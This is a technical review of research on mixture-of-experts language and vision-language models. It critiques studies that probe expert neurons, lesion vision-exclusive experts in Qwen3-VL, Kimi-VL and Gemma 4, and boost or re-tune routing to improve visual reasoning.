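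In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee probed six dense and six mixture-of-experts language models for 58 concepts. These covered parts of speech, LaTeX, programming code and simple properties such as containing a digit. Probes using a single neuron often achieved near-perfect scores on experts. On dense models, they scored much lower and varied more between concepts. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons.

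The number of stored parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE and the dense OLMo-7B store about the same number, and OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many per token, yet OLMoE's best neurons detected the concepts more accurately. Sparser routing was also associated with cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates 25% of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 6.25%.

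However, the method favours experts because Herbst and colleagues tried every layer and every expert for each concept and reported the best result. For OLMoE, that is the best of 1,024 experts, but for OLMo-7B it is the best of only 32 layers. The advantage also grows with sparsity in the comparison above, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has 256.

Second, they trained and tested each expert's probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If a neuron responds to both digits and French words, but the router sends the French words elsewhere, it looks like a pure digit neuron. This is a fair description of what the neuron does in that model, but its selectivity comes partly from the router. Filtering can also unbalance the positive and negative examples. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive gets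 an F1 score of 0.97, and a search for the best expert would tend to select such cases.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they describe their comparison as one of upper bounds. They test each probe on a held-out quarter of the tokens, which prevents it from scoring well by memorising its training examples. This doesn't correct for picking the best of many probes, which may have scored well by chance. They don't mention adjusting for the size of the search or rebalancing after filtering.

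A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. An OLMoE expert that received an equal share of the 5,000 tokens per concept would have about 156 test tokens, while a dense layer would have 1,250. If every probe's true accuracy were 90% and their errors were independent, the best of 1,024 experts would score about 97% and the best of 32 dense layers about 92%. Real probes differ in quality and their errors are related, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

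A fairer comparison would give the dense model the same advantages. Researchers could sort its tokens into 64 groups by hidden state, probe each group separately, rebalance the examples and report the best result. Without that comparison, the study shows that mixture-of-experts models contain some very clean neurons for these concepts, but not that their typical neuron is cleaner than a dense model's.

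### What experts add to the hidden state

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages where its weighted output was largest, since an expert can receive a token but contribute almost nothing. They then used the model's output matrix to find the words that the output made more likely, as ExpertLens does with router directions. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these words and 20 passages.

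Most labels scored well on a lenient test, but the failures show that a few striking examples can mislead. One expert's label described verbs of "achievement and overcoming" after words like "can" or "to", but it scored only 0.18 because the expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

Herbst and colleagues checked whether the labels describe an expert's effect on the output. They took 30 OLMoE experts and had a language model write 20 test sentences for each from its label alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should respond to "the" and make "room" more likely. To estimate each expert's contribution to the expected word, they multiplied the expert's output by the word's entry in the output matrix.

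In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects exactly eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected under uniform routing. The labels thus predict selection on these sentences, but only the cases where the labelled expert ranked first are evidence about what it contributes. Herbst and colleagues call this a causal test, but they calculated the contributions without removing any expert.

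Their most direct comparison of inputs and outputs divides the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens and measures how far an expert's tokens differ from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The table shows the results for three OLMoE experts, using 5,000 groups.

| Expert | Apparent function | Difference in inputs | Difference in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
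| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Continuing text about role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Recognising fragments of Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives a nearly average mixture of tokens but consistently makes closing brackets more likely, so a list of its most frequent input tokens would not reveal its function. The name expert has distinctive inputs but more varied outputs.

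The input measure ignores context, so it makes routing look less informative than it is. The LaTeX expert receives letters and punctuation that are common everywhere, but it is most active inside dense mathematical notation. A researcher who read the surrounding text would probably connect the expert with LaTeX, though not necessarily with closing brackets.

Herbst and colleagues conclude from such cases that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering broad subjects. They also point out that, in OLMoE's late layers, the outputs look much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging groups can hide differences but not create them, so finer groups would tend to raise any expert's score. The individual cases are better evidence for narrow tasks, though they don't show how common such experts are.

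### Readable experts and readable routing

An expert can be interpretable even if its routing is not. One expert in the RouterInterp study handled both medical conditions and electronic components. If it had one neuron that responded only to medical conditions and another that responded only to electronic components, someone could tell which topic was present by examining the neurons, but not from the routing record alone.

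Clean experts and mixed routing may have a common cause. If unrelated topics interfere little inside an expert, as Lasy and colleagues argue, training may lead the router to combine them. When Lasy and colleagues labelled OLMoE's experts by their strongest outputs, as Herbst and colleagues did, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero as predictions of routing.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured the link between routing and neurons in six models, using text about subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. They scored the importance of each neuron j in expert i for a subject as

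importance = √(Σ (gᵢ aⱼ)²) · ‖wⱼ‖

where the sum runs over all tokens in the subject's texts, gᵢ is the expert's routing weight, aⱼ is the neuron's activation and wⱼ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while different subjects shared 15% to 24%.

For a given subject, 13% to 23% of experts on average held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important only for that subject. Those neurons made up only part of these experts, which were also used for other subjects. Experts with a disproportionate share of a subject's neurons also tended to receive more of its tokens, with median rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the models.

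Some of this correlation arises because a neuron's importance rises with the number of tokens its expert receives. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Routing therefore only weakly indicates which experts hold the neurons important to a subject. Importance also measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, so even a perfect correlation would not show what the neuron does for that subject.

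### What researchers have tested in vision-language models

None of the vision-language studies covered so far includes a comparable test of content. Marsili and colleagues decoded router directions and recorded which experts image tokens activate, but they did not decode the experts' outputs. Ge and colleagues lesioned experts to test whether a model depends on them. In a multimodal study, Ying and colleagues measured what proportion of each expert's neurons a task activates. Tangtartharakul and Storrs, who mention this study, point out that the measurement identifies the neurons a task uses but not what those neurons encode.

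The forced-routing method would be easy to apply to vision-language models. A researcher could pass the same image tokens through all 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-VL and compare the output vectors, using images in which subject and texture vary independently. This would show whether an expert that seems to specialize in animals responds to the animals or to their fur.

Translating those outputs into words would be less reliable than in a text model, because Qwen3-VL learns to predict text and nothing in its training directly requires an image token's hidden state to predict the next token. An expert's output for an image token affects the answer only when later text tokens attend to that token, so a test of the expert's function would have to trace the output through those attention steps.

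## Does the model depend on the experts that image tokens use?

A model may use an expert without needing it. Neuroscientists see the same problem in brain scans. A region can be active during a task that patients can still do after losing that region, because other regions take over. Ge and colleagues tested for this in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4 by removing groups of experts and measuring what each model could no longer do. In all three models, removing the experts that process almost only image tokens hurt performance little or not at all. The models depended more on their experts while processing text, even when the question was about a picture.

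### Finding the experts that image tokens use

To decide which experts to remove, Ge and colleagues made a routing map. For each expert e, they computed an image load, P(e | image), which is the share of a layer's image-token selections that go to e. The text load, P(e | text), is the same share for text tokens. The balanced text share combines them:

balanced text share = P(e | text) ÷ (P(e | text) + P(e | image))

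If an expert receives 2% of image selections and 0.1% of text selections, its balanced text share is 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 5%. In Qwen3-VL, this expert would also count as vision-exclusive, because its image load is more than ten times its text load and above the uniform load of 1/128, or 0.78%. By this definition, Qwen3-VL has 727 vision-exclusive experts (12% of its experts), Kimi-VL has 144 (9%) and Gemma 4 has 123 (3%). The vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL receive 25% of image selections but 0.6% of text selections in the same prompts.

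Marsili and colleagues counted 462 strongly image-leaning experts using the raw text share. They sampled equal numbers of image and text tokens, so the raw and balanced shares are identical. Ge and colleagues criticise the raw share because it would make 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts look like vision experts. This is true of Ge and colleagues' own prompts, which have 18 image tokens for every text token, but the problem doesn't affect the count of 462.

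The two formulas also rank experts in the same order and differ only in where a given cut-off falls. When Ge and colleagues removed the 462 experts with the lowest text share in their own data, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points on any test.

### Re-routing, zeroing and scoped lesions

Ge and colleagues removed experts in two ways. Re-routing excludes an expert before the router selects the top k, so its tokens go to their next-best experts. Zeroing lets the router select the expert as usual but leaves its output out of the sum.

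Suppose k is 2 and four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, which gives the top two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a researcher then removes expert 1 by re-routing, experts 2 and 3 process the token with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. If the researcher zeroes expert 1 instead, the layer adds only 0.27 times expert 2's output. Re-routing therefore tests whether other experts can replace the missing one, while zeroing tests whether the model still works without a replacement.

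Removing hundreds of experts could harm a model no matter which ones they are. As a control, Ge and colleagues also removed random sets of experts from outside the vision-exclusive set, with the same number in each layer.

An ordinary lesion removes an expert at every position, so it can't show whether the model needed that expert to process the picture, read the question or write the answer. Ge and colleagues therefore introduced the scoped lesion, which removes experts only at image positions or only at text positions. If the input is a photograph of a dog and the question "Is the dog asleep?", a lesion at image positions removes experts only from the tokens that represent the photograph. The question and answer tokens keep all their experts, but they still receive information from the altered image tokens through attention. A lesion at text positions removes experts from the question and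 answer tokens and leaves the image tokens intact.

### What the models lose without their experts

The five main tests, with 120 questions each, are POPE (whether objects are present), MMVP (pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse), V* (small objects), ZoomBench (fine details) and TextVQA (text in photographs). Three harder tests, with 100 to 120 questions each, cover high-resolution and real-world images.

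Ge and colleagues also looked at the 16 experts in each layer with the highest image load (8 in Kimi-VL). In Qwen3-VL, this group contains 344 vision-exclusive experts and 424 dual-use experts, which text tokens also use. The two sets have similar image loads, 16.5% and 17.7%, so they differ mainly in how often text tokens use them.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five main tests except in the last row, which covers only TextVQA. Ge and colleagues zeroed the experts in the rows for all routed experts and re-routed the tokens in the other rows.

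| Experts removed | Positions | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive | All | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random, same number | All | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Dual-use | All | −37.5 | −2.8 | −13.5 |
| Dual-use | Image | −1.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Dual-use | Text | −34.8 | −1.3 | −10.2 |
| All routed experts | Image | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All routed experts | Text | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |
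| All routed experts, TextVQA only | Image | −11.7 | −16.7 | −55.0 |

Removing Qwen3-VL's 727 vision-exclusive experts lowers scores by less than one point on average, and zeroing them has much the same effect. Removing the random sets lowers scores more, but it also disrupts text more. Based on the loads above, a random set of 727 other experts would receive about 13% of text selections and 10% of image selections. The random control therefore shows that removing the vision-exclusive experts does less harm than removing most others, but not that they matter less for processing images.

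Comparing the two high-load groups is more informative, because their image loads are almost equal. Over all eight tests, removing the 344 vision-exclusive experts lowers the score by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 dual-use experts lowers it by 31.5. Removing the dual-use experts only at text positions lowers the score by 30.0 points, compared with 1.0 when they are removed only at image positions. Removing them also lowers the score on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without images, by 22 points. Qwen3-VL seems to need these experts for handling language in general.

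Heavy use by text tokens doesn't reliably show that the model needs an expert either. When Ge and colleagues removed the 768 experts that text tokens use most, Qwen3-VL still scored 90.8% on POPE. It scored 54.2% when they removed the 424 dual-use experts instead, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. On written TextVQA answers, it scored 50.0% without the text-heavy experts and 15.6% without the dual-use ones.

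The dual-use result is also much weaker in the other models. In Kimi-VL, removing the dual-use experts lowers the average score by only 2.8 points, although it lowers the V* score by 10. Another group matters more: the 197 experts that image and text tokens both use at or above the uniform rate. Removing them only at text positions lowers the average score by 4.8 points and the TextVQA score by 16.7.

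Silencing every routed expert at text positions causes much larger losses in all three models, but some damage was inevitable because a model produces its answer at those positions. Qwen3-VL's score on ARC-Easy falls by 72.5 points to 26%, about the level of guessing among four options. The 45-point loss on visual questions is therefore weak evidence about vision. Silencing every expert at image positions lowers Qwen3-VL's score on the visual questions by only 3 points, which is more surprising because image tokens make up about 95% of the tokens in these prompts. Qwen3-VL has no shared experts, so its language model can answer most of these questions using only attention to process the image tokens.

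Reading text in images is the clearest exception. TextVQA scores fall in all three models when they have no routed experts at image positions. In Qwen3-VL, the score on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which also involves reading text, falls by 11.7 points, while none of the other six tests falls by more than 2.5.

With 120 questions each, the tests are too small to measure minor losses. If removing the vision-exclusive experts changed whether one answer in ten was correct, the 95% interval around the average change across five tests would be about ±2.5 points. The results therefore rule out a large average loss, but not a loss of one or two points. There may also be a small loss on particular tasks. MMVP is the only test in Gemma 4 where the 95% interval for the change in accuracy excludes zero, with a drop of 5.8 points, or seven questions. Removing the same experts only at image positions produces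 the same loss, which would be consistent with these experts playing a small role in telling similar images apart.

Most of the scores also depend on very short answers. Ge and colleagues score multiple-choice and yes/no questions from the first token of the answer, so these tests don't show whether a long explanation of a picture would get worse. They also tested how well Qwen3-VL predicts human captions, and removing its vision-exclusive experts raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 2.34.

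### Redundant experts and unnecessary ones

Ge and colleagues ruled out two possible explanations for why vision-exclusive experts are easy to remove from Qwen3-VL, namely that they receive only unimportant patches or that they produce almost no output. On V*, patches of the object a question was about went to these experts at 2.7 times the uniform rate, compared with 2.3 times for the background, and patches with more detail went to them more often. To measure output, they divided the length of each expert's output vector by the length of its input vector. The ratio was 0.175 for vision-exclusive experts, 0.191 for the dual-use group and 0.164 for all experts.

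They also tested whether the experts respond to shapes even in text, using pictures made of keyboard characters. The tokens from these pictures went to vision-exclusive experts about as often as they would under uniform routing, and much more often than tokens from ordinary captions did. But shuffling the characters, which made the pictures unrecognisable, hardly changed the routing. These experts seem to receive strings of characters that don't look like language, whether or not the strings depict anything.

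Ge and colleagues conclude that expert identity is "degenerate" at image positions, a neuroscience term meaning that different parts can do the same job. The evidence is strongest in Gemma 4. Removing its vision-exclusive experts lowers its score by about 1 point, but silencing all the routed experts at image positions lowers it by 25.5. The model needs some expert computation there, and the remaining experts can evidently do enough of it. However, Gemma 4's vision-exclusive experts do a smaller share of the work than those in Qwen3-VL. The 84 with the highest image loads receive 13% of image selections, while 396 dual-use experts receive 60%.

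Silencing all the vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL together lowers performance by only 3 points. The loss should be large if these experts did necessary work that others could take over, so redundancy among experts can't be the whole explanation. On these tests, most of the experts' work on image tokens seems to be unnecessary rather than duplicated. The vision encoder has already processed the image, and attention can carry its features to the question and answer.

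Pruning also shows that the removable experts aren't merely substitutes for one another. Ge and colleagues removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts together with the 727 least-used ones, 24% of all the experts in Qwen3-VL. No test score fell by more than 5 points, whereas removing a random set of the same size lowered the V* score by 11.6 points.

It is unclear why Gemma 4 depends so much more on its experts at image positions. Its dense network still processes every image token during the lesion, while Qwen3-VL has no feed-forward computation left at those positions, so Gemma 4 might be expected to lose less. Concentrated routing is a possible cause, since the 16 busiest experts in each layer of Gemma 4 receive 73% of image selections, compared with 34% in Qwen3-VL. But Kimi-VL without its balancing bias routes images about as narrowly as Gemma 4, and it loses only 3.8 points when its experts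 are silenced at image positions.

The number of image tokens might matter too. Ge and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a much lower limit on tokens per image than the other two models, so each token may have to carry more information. Repeating the lesion at different token counts would test this.

### Where vision-exclusive experts come from

Ge and colleagues argue that load balancing creates most vision-exclusive experts. When image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, the router can even out usage by spreading the image tokens over experts that text rarely uses. They tested this idea in two ways.

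The first test resembles studies of how other senses take over the visual cortex in blind people. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL for 1,200 steps on text alone, about 19 million tokens. They updated the routers and small sets of added weights in every expert, and varied only how the training handled balancing and the vision-exclusive experts. If balancing keeps text away from these experts or pushes it towards them, the share of text they receive should differ between training methods. Uniform routing would send them 11.8% of the text.

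| Training on text alone | Text selections going to vision-exclusive experts | Text loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 1.157 |
| No balancing | 3.1% | 0.874 |
| Penalty, strength 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.874 |
| Penalty, strength 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.876 |
| Penalty of 0.01, vision-exclusive experts frozen | 3.6% | 0.874 |
| Penalty of 0.01, vision-exclusive experts blocked | 2.9% | 0.876 |
| Learned bias, slow updates | 11.3% | 0.936 |
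| Learned bias, fast updates | 9.9% | 0.934 |

The router sent large amounts of text to these experts only when the learned bias forced it to. Freezing the experts didn't change the penalty's effect, so the change came from the router, not from experts adapting to text. Using the extra experts didn't help the model predict text, and the bias made its predictions slightly worse. The bias also raised the vision-exclusive experts' share of image selections from 27% to 59%, because it favours those experts for every token, including image tokens.

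After 400 more steps of training on image captions, the models scored within two questions of a control model on each of four visual tests, except that one of the models with a bias answered three fewer questions correctly on TextVQA. Each test had only 40 questions, so one question was worth 2.5 points and smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The text-only training also used only about a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 2 trillion tokens in Qwen3-VL's mixed training. The experiment shows that balancing can change which tokens existing experts receive, but it doesn't show how those experts became vision-exclusive.

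Removing the balancing bias from Kimi-VL is a more direct test. Ge and colleagues set the bias to zero in the trained model, so that the experts' original scores alone determined which ones each token used. The number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, 40 of them among the original 144. The eight busiest experts per layer received 54% of image selections, up from 27%. No test score changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise for 120 questions.

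So the bias accounts for most of Kimi-VL's vision-exclusive experts, and the model performs about as well without the routing pattern the bias produces. But the removed bias can't explain the remaining 53. The router's weights also developed while the bias was active, so a Kimi-VL trained without balancing could have more or fewer than 53. The same test is impossible in Qwen3-VL, which has no bias to remove.

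The bias might also help explain a disagreement about Kimi-VL. Marsili and colleagues found that most of its experts were close to neutral, while Ge and colleagues found 208 of 1,664 with a balanced text share of at most 5%. Marsili and colleagues define selection by the router's probabilities and don't mention the bias. If they left it out, they would have measured a different routing pattern. The two studies also used different text and images, which alone could explain the disagreement.

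### Agreement and disagreement from other ablations

*FastMMoE* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that models need fewer experts for image tokens than for text tokens. It reduced the number of experts per token from eight to four in InternVL3.5, starting in an early layer. The average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.7 points when the reduction applied to image tokens and by 2.7 points when it applied to text tokens. DeepSeek-VL2 kept 99.4% of its original performance when, from the tenth layer onwards, image tokens could use only the shared experts.

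The shared experts did matter, especially for reading text. When Xia and colleagues removed half of the routed experts for image tokens in later layers, DeepSeek-VL2 scored 81.1 on OCRBench, a test of text recognition. When they also removed one of the two shared experts, the score fell to 70.8, while scores on the other five benchmarks barely changed. This agrees with the TextVQA results and shows that experts left out of the routing record can do necessary processing of image tokens.

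Their other results suggest that it still matters somewhat which experts process image tokens. When they kept the four experts with the highest routing weights for each image token, InternVL3.5 averaged 80.0 on the four benchmarks. It averaged 79.0 with four random experts and 74.2 with the four lowest-weighted ones. Reading again accounted for most of the drop, with OCRBench scores falling from 87.2 for the best choice to 74.8 for the worst.

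Reducing image tokens to one or two experts also harmed InternVL3.5 sharply, which seems to conflict with the small cost of silencing every expert in Qwen3-VL. The difference may come from how the remaining outputs are weighted. Xia and colleagues rescale the weights so that they always sum to one. If an image token's k expert outputs are perpendicular and equally long, keeping the m with the highest weights changes the direction of their weighted sum by an angle θ, where

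cos θ ≥ √(m/k)

Keeping four of the eight experts can turn the sum by up to 45 degrees, and keeping one can turn it by up to 69 degrees. If the eight weights start out equal, a single expert at full weight also produces a vector 2.8 times as long as the original sum. Zeroing all eight experts adds nothing, which may do less harm than adding a long vector in the wrong direction. Xia and colleagues found that expert outputs were nearly perpendicular in most layers, but the models and benchmarks also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

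Image tokens may also need their experts less because the experts change them less. In *MoDES*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states in Kimi-VL before and after each feed-forward step and found smaller changes for image tokens than for text tokens, so their expert-skipping method skips far more experts for image tokens. *DecoMoE* (2026) reports that routing spreads image tokens across nearly all of a pool of 128 experts, while text tokens usually need about 50 to 80. Such broad routing would make any one expert's contribution easier to replace.

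Dense models show similar results, although they have no routers or load balancing. In *ViCA* (2026), a dense model retrained to skip every feed-forward update for image tokens performed nearly as well as the original. *ShortV* (2025) found that many layers in dense models can leave image tokens unchanged with little effect on the output. The last layer's changes to image tokens can't affect the answer, because no later layer passes them on to text tokens. Load balancing may therefore explain which experts image tokens use, but it isn't needed to explain why models depend so little on feed-forward processing at image positions.

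How much the model needs that processing also varies by task. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that turning off either attention or feed-forward updates for image tokens improved results on hallucination tests. On general reasoning tests, the effect was small, but the feed-forward updates mattered more than attention between image tokens.

*Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) tested the permanent removal of experts on complete benchmarks. The method scores each expert by how much a layer's output changes without it. It computes one score for text tokens and another for the 2% of image tokens that text tokens attend to least, which mostly show background. It then keeps experts that matter for text and removes those that mainly affect the background tokens.

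To check this choice, Kim removed a quarter of InternVL3.5's experts, selected in different ways, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. At text positions, the divergence was 0.30 after removing the experts most involved with background, 0.48 after removing random experts and 1.13 after removing those least involved with background. At image positions, the corresponding values were 1.24, 1.01 and 1.30. The experts most involved with background therefore affect image tokens, but this matters less for the text that the model writes. The check used only ten samples, and these experts are not necessarily vision-exclusive.

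Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 kept 97% to 99% of their average performance on eight multimodal benchmarks when the full method removed a quarter of their experts, and 89% to 94% when it removed half. The loss on questions about charts was larger than average. Qwen3-VL's score on ChartQA fell from 85.3 to 69.6 when it lost half of its experts.

Kim had chosen which experts to remove using detailed image captions, few of them about charts. After replacing 300 of the 1,000 samples with charts and written reasoning about them, Kim again removed half of the experts, and the model scored 83.5. Changing only the samples used to measure importance for text changed whether 776 of the 6,144 experts were removed, compared with 248 when only the image samples changed. The experts needed for charts therefore seem to matter mainly at text positions, which fits the results of the scoped lesions.

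The chart result also suggests that a small set of tests can be misleading. None of the five main tests in the lesion study focuses on charts, medical scans or satellite images, for which Marsili and colleagues found specialised routing. Testing Qwen3-VL on these images without its 727 vision-exclusive experts would show whether some of those experts are necessary for less common kinds of image.

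## Does acting on the routing improve the model?

Besides lesioning models, researchers have tried to improve them by boosting the experts that suit a task, training only those experts, or skipping experts that a token doesn't need. If routing records carry information about experts, using them to choose experts should work better than choosing at random. In the two studies that compared these, it usually did, but only by a few points.

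### Problems that a model solves as text but not as images

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, turned each of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH500 benchmark into three images, one in a printed font, one in a handwriting font, and one in the handwriting font on a light grey grid. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of the problems as text, but 89.0%, 88.2% and 87.4% as images, in that order.

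Most of the extra errors seem to come from faulty reasoning. For each image version, the model failed 22 to 29 problems that it had solved as text. A language model classified 68% to 73% of these failures as reasoning errors rather than misreading, but Xu and colleagues report no human check of the classification. In an example from a related benchmark, a beanstalk starts at 4 feet and doubles every day, and the question is how many days it will take to pass a window 20 feet up. Qwen3-VL read all the numbers correctly but counted the starting height as day 1, so it answered four days instead of three. Telling the model to transcribe the problem before solving it did not help.

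They also tested whether the model represents the same content differently in images and text. They showed it a picture of a digit followed by "+ 2 =", subtracted the text vector for that digit from the image tokens' hidden states, and added the vector for another digit. When they did this in layers 8 to 42, the answer changed to fit the new digit more than 90% of the time. Images and text therefore share a representation of single digits in these layers, though this may not hold for diagrams.

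Xu and colleagues propose routing distraction as an explanation. They hypothesize that image input leads the router to underuse the experts that the reasoning requires.

### Domain experts and routing divergence

To find these experts, they compare how often the router selects each expert e on two sets of text:

ΔΦ(e) = Φ(e, domain text) − Φ(e, general text)

where Φ is the share of tokens that have e among their top k experts. An expert counts as a domain expert if the difference exceeds 0.3. For example, an expert that processes 45% of the tokens in mathematical word problems and 10% of those in general instructions has a difference of 0.35. This is a strict threshold for Qwen3-VL, where the uniform rate is 6.25%.

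The mathematics experts were mostly in the middle layers. Xu and colleagues found visual experts by comparing general instructions shown as images with the same instructions as text. They used a lower threshold of 0.2 because 0.3 left too few experts. These visual experts were mostly in the early and last layers. Because the images showed only text, they may differ from the experts that favour photographs.

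To measure how much an image changes the routing, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of a layer's selections that go to expert i for the text and image versions of a problem, and let mᵢ be their average. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if both versions use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they share no experts. If the text version splits its selections 80/20 between two experts and the image version splits them 20/80, the divergence is 0.28. Xu and colleagues averaged the divergence over all problems, counting only prompt tokens.

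The three image versions diverged from the text by almost the same amount in the early and last layers. In layers 6 to 42, the versions with lower accuracy diverged more. But this link is based on only three versions, and two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six. The best version also solved only eight more of the 500 problems than the worst. A messier image could change the routing and harm the reasoning without one causing the other.

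The measure also counts any change in routing, whichever experts gain or lose tokens, so it can't show that the mathematics experts were used less, which the hypothesis requires. Xu and colleagues call the link a correlation and say that establishing strict causality would take more controlled interventions.

### Boosting the domain experts

Their own intervention raises the router scores of the domain experts while the model works on a problem:

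new score = old score + λ · s

where s is the standard deviation of all the experts' scores in that layer. Take the earlier example of four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k = 2. Here s is about 1.1, so λ = 0.5 adds 0.55. If expert 2 is a domain expert, its weight rises from 0.27 to 0.39. If expert 3 is one, its score rises only to 0.65, and the router still doesn't select it. This "soft" boost thus favours domain experts that were already close to selection. A "hard" version raises their scores to the highest in the layer, which would give experts 1 and 3 equal weights.

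Xu and colleagues chose the domain experts for each task from 20 text examples. They tested three models on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain text problems shown as images, and the other three contain figures or scenes. As a control, they gave the soft boost to the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No boost | Random experts | Domain experts, hard | Domain experts, soft |
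|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.65 | 27.84 | 29.38 | 31.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24 | 56.25 | 56.42 | 60.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 47.14 | 44.68 | 49.10 |

The soft boost improved all three models. The largest gain on any benchmark was 3.17 points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, which covers geometry and function graphs. On the handwriting version of MATH500, Qwen3-VL rose from 88.2% to 89.4%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to its score on text. Some gains are tiny, such as Qwen3-VL's in chemistry and physics, which amount to two questions out of 93 in chemistry and one out of 86 in physics. Xu and colleagues averaged 16 runs, which reduces variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

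Boosting random experts lowered the average in every model, so arbitrary changes to the routing don't explain the gains. However, this is a weak control, because domain experts are by definition those the router often selects for similar text, while a random set includes many it would rarely select. Boosting experts that the router selects equally often on general text would be a fairer comparison.

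A control with mismatched reference texts comes closer to this. For MathVerse, Xu and colleagues also chose experts using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that mostly need arithmetic. With these experts, the gain fell from 1.91 to 0.25 points in Qwen3-VL and from 3.17 to 1.90 in Kimi-VL, and in Llama 4 Scout a gain of 1.02 became a loss of 1.01. The kind of mathematics in the reference texts therefore seems to matter, although Kimi-VL kept more than half of its gain.

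The method also needs tuning for each model. The best value of λ was about 0.5 for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL but 0.2 for Llama 4 Scout, which selects only one routed expert per token. Kimi-VL did best with a boost in layers 0 to 20. Adding the early layers in Llama 4 Scout or the late layers in Qwen3-VL pushed the average below the unboosted score. Xu and colleagues compared these layer ranges on the same six benchmarks they used to measure the gains, and they reported results from the best range for each model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the best of several settings.

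### How boosting fits with the lesions

Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL loses only 3 points on visual questions when all the experts at image positions are switched off. This suggests that sending image tokens to unsuitable experts should do little harm. The two results are compatible if the boost works mainly at text positions, where the model writes out its reasoning. An image can still affect routing there through attention.

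The available measurements aren't enough to confirm this. Xu and colleagues measured divergence only in the prompt, and they didn't test the boost separately at image and text positions. Their rendered problems also require the model to read text in images, and in the lesion study that ability did depend on experts at image positions. Applying the boost only to image tokens in one test and only to answer tokens in another would show where it helps.

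### Copying the routing of solved problems

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *R2-T2*, correct the routing for one question at a time, using similar questions that the model has already answered correctly. They tested two models, MoAI and MoVA, whose experts are larger components than feed-forward networks. MoAI's six experts are attention modules that combine different sources of information, and MoVA's are mostly vision encoders. The most successful version of the method has four steps:

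1. Find the five solved examples whose questions are most similar to the new one.
2. Run the model on these examples with the new question's routing weights, and measure the error in its answers. More similar examples count for more.
3. Adjust the routing weights by gradient descent to reduce this error, for ten steps.
4. Answer the new question with the adjusted weights.

In one example, MoAI had to say where a chair was in relation to a tennis racket. Its router at first gave more weight to an expert that aligns visual features with language, and the model answered incorrectly. The adjustment moved most of the weight to an expert that draws on object detection, and the model then answered correctly.

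Accuracy on MMBench rose from 74.3% to 81.2% for MoVA and from 79.3% to 85.2% for MoAI. On a test of spatial understanding, the method corrected 28% of the wrong answers and made 2% of the right ones wrong. Li and colleagues computed an upper bound by using the correct answer to adjust the weights, which gave 87.6% on MMBench for MoVA and 92.1% for MoAI. They state that their method captures 70% to 80% of the possible improvement, but the share calculated from their results is between 35% and 61%, depending on the model and benchmark. The upper bound may exaggerate the router's mistakes, since a search that uses the correct answer can find weights that produce it for the wrong reasons.

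When Li and colleagues' method copies from 20 examples instead of five, and so includes more distant neighbours, MoAI's average gain over eight benchmarks falls from about 6 points to about 2. This suggests that similarity matters, but they don't compare the method with copying from randomly chosen examples. Some of the gain could also come from the method's access to thousands of questions with known answers. The method uses nearly seven times as much computation per question as the original model.

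*Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) later applied a similar idea to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a text model with ordinary experts. It adjusts the model's routing during use and reports that the changes concentrate on one subset of experts for programming and a different subset for mathematics.

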